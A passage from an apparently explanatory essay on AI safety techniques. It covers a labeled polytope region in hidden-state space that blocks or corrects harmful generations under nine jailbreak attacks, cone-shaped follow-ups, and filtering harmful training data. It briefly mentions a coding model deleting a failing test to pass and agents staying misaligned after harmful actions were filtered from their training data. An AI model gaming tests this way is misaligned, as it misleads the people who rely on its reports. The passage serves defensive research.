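- For a safe example: the sum over all rules of max(0, m + w_k · f − c_k).
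- For an unsafe example: max(0, m − w_z · f + c_z), for one rule z that the method assigns to it.

Safe examples must satisfy every rule by a safety margin m, while an unsafe example has to break only one. Different rules can therefore cover different harms. Two more terms keep the features sparse and the weights small.

Before the model produces each token, the method checks whether the model's hidden state is inside the region. If it is, nothing changes. Otherwise, the method looks for the smallest change that satisfies every rule, measured as the sum of the absolute changes to all the numbers in the state, and the model continues from the corrected state. Suppose, ignoring the extra network, that the only rule is f₁ + 2f₂ ≤ 4 and the current state is (2, 2), which gives 6. Lowering f₂ by 1 is enough, while lowering f₁ alone would take a change of 2, so the method moves the state to (2,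 1). In practice, it takes only a few approximate steps toward the solution.

Chen and colleagues tested the polytope against nine ways of tricking a model into harmful answers. For each model, they trained it on examples from the three most effective attacks, so the average also includes attacks not used in training. They checked for lost ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

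| Model | Successful attacks before | Successful attacks after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 12.9% | 0.3% | 45.8%, 45.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 55.8% | 3.3% | 63.4%, 63.3% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 27.6% | 11.8% | about 52.7% both times |

Ministral's MMLU score fell to 28.5 percent when the model refused every text the polytope flagged, so the correction step matters. But the corrected model often produced incoherent text under attack. Incoherent text is unlikely to help an attacker, so some of the improved resistance to attacks may come from breaking the model's output, which a multiple-choice test like MMLU would not reveal.

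A more accurate safety classifier is not always better at correcting a model's behavior. An ordinary neural network classified safe and unsafe texts more accurately than the polytope on all three models (97 versus 91 percent on Llama 2), but it was less effective at steering the model away from harmful answers.

### What the labels change

Here, labels determine which actions fall inside the region, as frequency did in the earlier methods. The labels can come from human annotators or from a record of which attacks succeeded. Labeling trips through the fire door unsafe would exclude them even if one porter in three used it, and a good action that appeared only once could stay in the region if someone had labeled it safe. The labels therefore separate rare good actions from rare harmful ones, which no frequency cutoff could do.

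Unlike convex constraint learning, which excludes unfamiliar behavior, a polytope learned from labels admits everything that does not cross one of its surfaces. Suppose safe examples have feature values between 1 and 3 and unsafe ones between 6 and 8. A learned rule might put the boundary at 4.5, and a text with a value of −100 would then count as safe, although it is unlike any labeled example. New kinds of harm may therefore count as safe by default.

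Annotators also need to see everything that makes an act harmful, or their labels won't be useful. An annotator who saw only the hot tub's page, or only Mei's record, would label the act safe.

In *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (July 2026), Uehara, Imai and colleagues followed up by asking how many surfaces such a region needs. Chen and colleagues had found that performance leveled off at around 20 to 30 surfaces. The follow-up trains a separate region for each of 14 categories of harm, using features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a long list of mostly inactive features from which the original can be reconstructed. On the instruction-tuned version of Qwen3.5-9B, two surfaces worked best for 12 of the 14 categories, and accuracy was between 95 and 99 percent. On the base version, accuracy ranged from 81 to 99 percent.

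Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat surfaces with cones. A text counts as unsafe if its features lie within a certain angle of a cone's axis, and training adjusts the angle. At 90 degrees the cone becomes a half-space again. When they trained one model on all the categories together, cones classified 95.6 percent of test examples correctly, compared with 94.0 percent for the polytope. Some of that difference comes from the scaling of the polytope's weights rather than its shape.

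The researchers ran only one test on a moderation task, using 482 prompts and the smaller Qwen2 model, and the practical gain was small. Adding a polytope raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4 to 84.1 percent, but lowered the share of harmless prompts allowed from 96.5 to 89.3 percent. They did not test deliberate attacks or kinds of harm missing from the training categories, so the high accuracy applies to harms and wording similar to those in the training data.

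### Filtering harmful data before training

Labels can also be used earlier, to remove harmful examples before a model learns from them. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that filtering out text related to biological threats produced models that lacked this knowledge and resisted later attempts to teach it to them. Filtering was much less dependable against tendencies such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests. The paper tentatively suggests that this is because these tendencies don't require precise knowledge.

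Filtering harmful behavior out of human data is more likely to limit a model when the behavior is complicated. If a model has never learned how to do something complicated, reinforcement learning is unlikely to find it by chance. But deleting a failing test takes one short command that any coding model knows, so a model could still easily do it even if every recording of programmers doing it were filtered out.

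Filters also miss many harmful pages. Mendu and colleagues trained a fast classifier that found 81 percent of the pages their larger model had labeled toxic. If it did as well on all of Common Crawl, filtering would cut the share of toxic pages from 4.1 to about 0.8 percent. But it found only 44 percent of the pages promoting hate and violence. The researchers also had not yet trained a language model on the filtered text to see whether its behavior improved.

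What a filter removes matters as much as how much it removes. A keyword filter aimed at self-harm may delete suicide-prevention advice. In the hospital, a filter that dropped every recording mentioning the fire door would also drop the one of the porter who walked up to it, read the alarm notice and turned back. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and tested the filtering strategies they found. The filters reduced harmful content, but they also worsened the underrepresentation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

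Removing harmful text can make later safety work harder. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), adding more posts from 4chan, a forum with much abusive content, made base models more toxic but also gave them a clearer internal representation of toxicity. After researchers steered these models away from toxicity, they were less toxic than models trained on cleaner text. A developer who plans to correct the model after training might therefore keep some harmful text, but would want cleaner data if the raw base model will serve as the limit.

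More selective filters remove examples likely to cause bad behavior, whether or not the examples look harmful. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) predicts how training data will change a model and uses those predictions to decide what to remove. On ordinary conversations that had already passed OpenAI's filter for training data, this often reduced misalignment, but the results were mixed compared with deleting the same number of examples at random. The advantage was clearer when the researchers deliberately made 10 percent of the data sycophantic. In that case, just training on half as much data did not help.

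Deleting the harmful actions from recorded trajectories can leave behind the habits that lead to them. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) filtered synthetic recordings from a model that had been prompted to misbehave, and agents trained on the remaining data were still misaligned. The tendency may have survived in the wording or order of the tool calls, but the experiments don't establish which. Recordings of people may not carry such traces in the same way.

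Training data can pass screening for harmful content and still make a model misaligned, as *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) and *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) both found.
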